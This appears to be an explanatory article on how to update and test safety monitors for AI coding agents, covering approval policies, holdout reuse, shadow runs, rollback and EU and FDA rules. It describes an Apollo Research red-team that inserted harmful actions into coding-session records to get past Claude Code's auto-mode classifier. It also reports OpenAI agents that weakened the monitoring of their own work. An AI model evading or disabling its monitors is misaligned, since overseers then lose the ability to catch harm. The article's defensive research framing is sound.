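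Comparing each version only with the one before it isn't enough, because small losses can add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated updates that passed if they improved either recall or specificity and lost no more than five percentage points on the other. Each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Each update passes, but every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. At that rate, 20 updates would take recall from 80% to 67.5%. Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep.

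Comparing each update only with the original version doesn't work well either, because an update can lose later gains and still pass. This policy did worst in a simulation where the proposed updates alternately improved and deteriorated. Requiring each update to hold up against every previously approved version controlled the decline but was somewhat cautious. Comparing only with the latest version gave better average performance in the same simulation, though Feng and colleagues had allowed that policy a less demanding statistical test.

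These guarantees weaken when the data change over time, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. Coding agents change often, so the team has to rerun old versions of the check on current cases rather than rely on their old scores.

### Why a sealed set wears out

Suppose the new rule fails the sealed test, and the team keeps adjusting and retesting it until the tenth version passes. Nobody trained on the sealed cases, but the team used them to choose among ten versions, so the pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt would have been.

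Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large this effect can be. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new cases. They then kept the attributes whose chance correlation with the label pointed the same way in both sets, and combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set but 50% on fresh data. The test score was inflated because the attributes had been selected partly for their chance fit to the test labels.

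The remedy is to release very little information each time. Dwork and colleagues describe a procedure that compares a result on the training data with the same result on the test data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, the developer gets the test result with random noise added. The procedure can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of the answers reveal overfitting.

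Short answers help because they limit how many different candidates the team could be led to. Suppose the sealed set has a one-in-a-million chance of badly misleading the team about any candidate chosen in advance. After ten answers of "pass" or "fail", there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and each could have led the team to a different next candidate. The chance that the set badly misleads the team about that candidate is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. If each answer were instead a score with 1,000 possible values, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences, and the bound would be useless.

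A team can use the same argument to decide when to replace the set. If at most two of 100 answers are "fail", there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 possible histories, so the bound is still only about 0.5%. A team whose updates nearly always pass can therefore keep its sealed set for a long time, but should retire it after a few failures. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) uses this principle to develop approval procedures for medical software, in which the developer learns only whether a modification passed. Because developers can't see what went wrong, they need a second, open set of cases for finding faults.

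### An attack set that Anthropic never saw

An outside tester can keep the set sealed more reliably than the developer can. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, describes in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) a pilot in which it attacked the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. Among other methods, its testers inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the work took two weeks and covered general failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

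Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the classifier had missed, along with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks together fell from 12% to 7%.

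Losing 2% of the attacks it used to catch matters because the classifier already caught most attacks. If it had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks and the update worked as it did on the unseen set, it would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the other 880, canceling nearly a third of the gain. Even an update meant only to tighten a check can therefore make it miss attacks it previously caught, and a developer who looks only at the overall miss rate won't notice.

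This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to attacks the developer hasn't seen. The attacks were synthetic and deliberately hard, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless actions the hardened version blocked in these tests. Apollo Research warns that extra context makes a monitor slower and more expensive and gives attackers more places to hide instructions for it. The company expects new monitor versions to lead to further campaigns. If developers have studied the old attacks, each campaign will need new ones they haven't seen.

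### Running both versions and going back

The sealed set contains only harms that somebody thought of, so the team also runs the new version beside the old one on live traffic. The old monitor still makes the decisions, and the software records what the new one would have done. Over a month, the new version would have dropped about 200 of the old one's flags. The team reads all the flagged files in that group and finds two in which an agent had added real customers to a generated list. It then limits the rule to files that haven't changed since the test-data program made them.

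Reading a random 50 of the 200 would have had a 56% chance of missing both. Even so, comparing the two versions finds harms that only the old one catches, with far less reading than a random audit of everything the monitor passed. The random audit is still necessary because the comparison can't reveal harms that both versions miss. The comparison also requires running a second monitor and delays the update by a month. It doesn't show how agents will behave once the new version's decisions take effect, so the team might next release it to a tenth of the agents.

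If something goes wrong after that, the team needs to be able to restore the old version. It should store that version's weights, threshold, instructions and rules together, since restoring only some of them could produce a monitor that nobody has tested. It should also decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, such as one confirmed leak that the old version would have flagged. Otherwise people may argue about the evidence while the leak continues. An old version becomes a worse fallback as the agents change, so the team has to keep testing it on the agents' latest work or be ready to restore an older agent as well.

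### A maintenance loop for safety classifiers

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, combine several of these steps in a loop without changing the classifier's weights. Two small probes, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones, read the classifier's internal state and estimate the chance that its verdict is wrong. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, it caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had let through. The change in the share of harmless content blocked ranged from −5.3 to +7.0 percentage points.

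When suspected errors rise, an alarm goes off, and the developer labels recent cases and updates the probes. An acceptance gate then tests the update on 300 labelled cases not used to fit it. The update passes if, compared with their levels before the change in traffic, recall is no more than five points lower and the share of harmless content blocked is no more than five points higher. The developer can make four attempts, each with 300 new labels, before having to retrain the classifier itself.

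Sandoval and Topcu ran 100 simulated episodes in which a new category of harm gradually appeared. They counted an episode as repaired if an update passed the gate. The loop repaired 79 episodes within the limit on labels, 64 of them at the first attempt, using a median of 600 labels. Without the limit, it repaired 87. Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates raised recall on unseen cases, and the median change was 1.4 points. Passing the gate is therefore better evidence that most updates did no serious damage than that they fixed something.

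The test is also fairly imprecise, because recall measured on 300 cases has a standard error of three to seven points. If the standard error is five points, an update that really loses ten points of recall has about a 16% chance of passing, and an update that loses nothing has the same chance of failing. Cutting the standard error from five points to one would take 25 times as many labels.

The alarm can also miss harms. In separate tests it went off in all 100 runs, but typically only once the new category made up 11.5% of traffic, so it could miss a rare but serious harm. When the researchers ran several harms one after another on the same system, two of the five series ended with a harm that set off no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so there were no labels to show whether the harm was getting through.

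The researchers simulated all the drift by introducing categories from a public dataset one at a time on a fixed schedule, and a language model supplied the labels. They say the method is untested on drift in live deployment. Real drift may mix several changes at once, and human labellers may be less consistent than the model was, so the 79% is best read as the method's result under favourable conditions.

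### Who may change the check

None of this helps if a person or an AI agent can bypass it by editing the monitor's settings. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers an October report in which OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work.

A developer shouldn't rely on the agent's reading of its instructions to prevent this. Agents' accounts should have no permission to change the monitor's code, threshold, rules, alerts or logs, or to read the sealed set. Where agents write most of a company's software, some will also work on the monitor. They can propose changes to it, but a person who didn't request the change should approve it, and the monitored agents should have no way to release it.

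A manager whose team is behind schedule because of false alarms also has a reason to approve a looser version of the monitor, so somebody else should have the final say. A separate approver slows down ordinary maintenance and has to be someone who understands the monitor but doesn't depend on the agents' output, and small companies may not have such a person.

### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence a system's future inputs, and must address any such loops with appropriate measures.

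The rule does not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, take effect on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed these dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, standards bodies had published only the one on quality management and were still developing the rest.

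The article doesn't specify a test, an audit rate or an acceptable loss of recall. It is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it by hand every month, or whether a monitor that gradually misses more cases of one harm counts as "biased". A monitor for a company's coding agents will often fall outside the high-risk categories.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in medical devices. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The idea comes from a 2019 FDA discussion paper, which Feng and colleagues criticised for giving no specific designs or requirements for deciding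 which updates to accept. The later guidance recommends that manufacturers define acceptance criteria in advance, but it is not binding and leaves them to propose criteria suited to each device.

Regulators have little experience with retraining. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) examined updates to AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found that the vast majority expanded what the device did or what its maker claimed for it. A few involved new training data. For example, one maker of heart ultrasound software reported 30% more training data, from three devices and two clinical sites.

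### Known holes and slow updates

Careful updating leaves a known weakness in the monitor unfixed while the team reviews, tests and compares, and attackers may know about it too. Composer's training loop could respond to a complaint within five hours, whereas the procedure above takes at least six weeks.

Most of that delay applies to changes that loosen the monitor, and waiting for those leads to more false alarms. Closing a gap in what the monitor catches requires tightening it, which the team can do within hours by adding a temporary rule. The permanent fix goes through the slower procedure, particularly if it changes the weights.

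Waiting can also be worth it when no temporary rule is available. Suppose a hole lets through five harmful actions a week, and testing the fix takes two weeks. Ten harmful actions get through while the team waits. If the team releases the fix untested, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it opens an equally large hole that nobody notices for six months, the expected number is 0.1 × 5 × 26 = 13, so waiting is only slightly better. If attackers start to share the first hole and it lets through 50 harmful actions a week, waiting would let through 100, and the team should release the fix at once and test it afterwards.

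Hospitals face the same choice with prediction models that have gone out of date. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, argue that staff should watch for planned changes, such as new treatment guidelines, monitor performance continuously, and rely on user complaints only as a last resort. This removes much of the delay because the team starts work before the model fails. They also point out that a model can't be corrected for some changes until enough new data has accumulated, however fast the approval process is.

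A hospital can switch off a failing model and let doctors use their own judgement, but switching off a monitor would leave the agents unwatched. The team should restrict the agents instead. If the team can't write a rule to catch the harm and can't yet trust a retrained monitor, it can take away the agents' access to customer records until the new version is ready. The agents will get less done in the meantime, which gives the company a reason to finish the tests quickly or to skip them.
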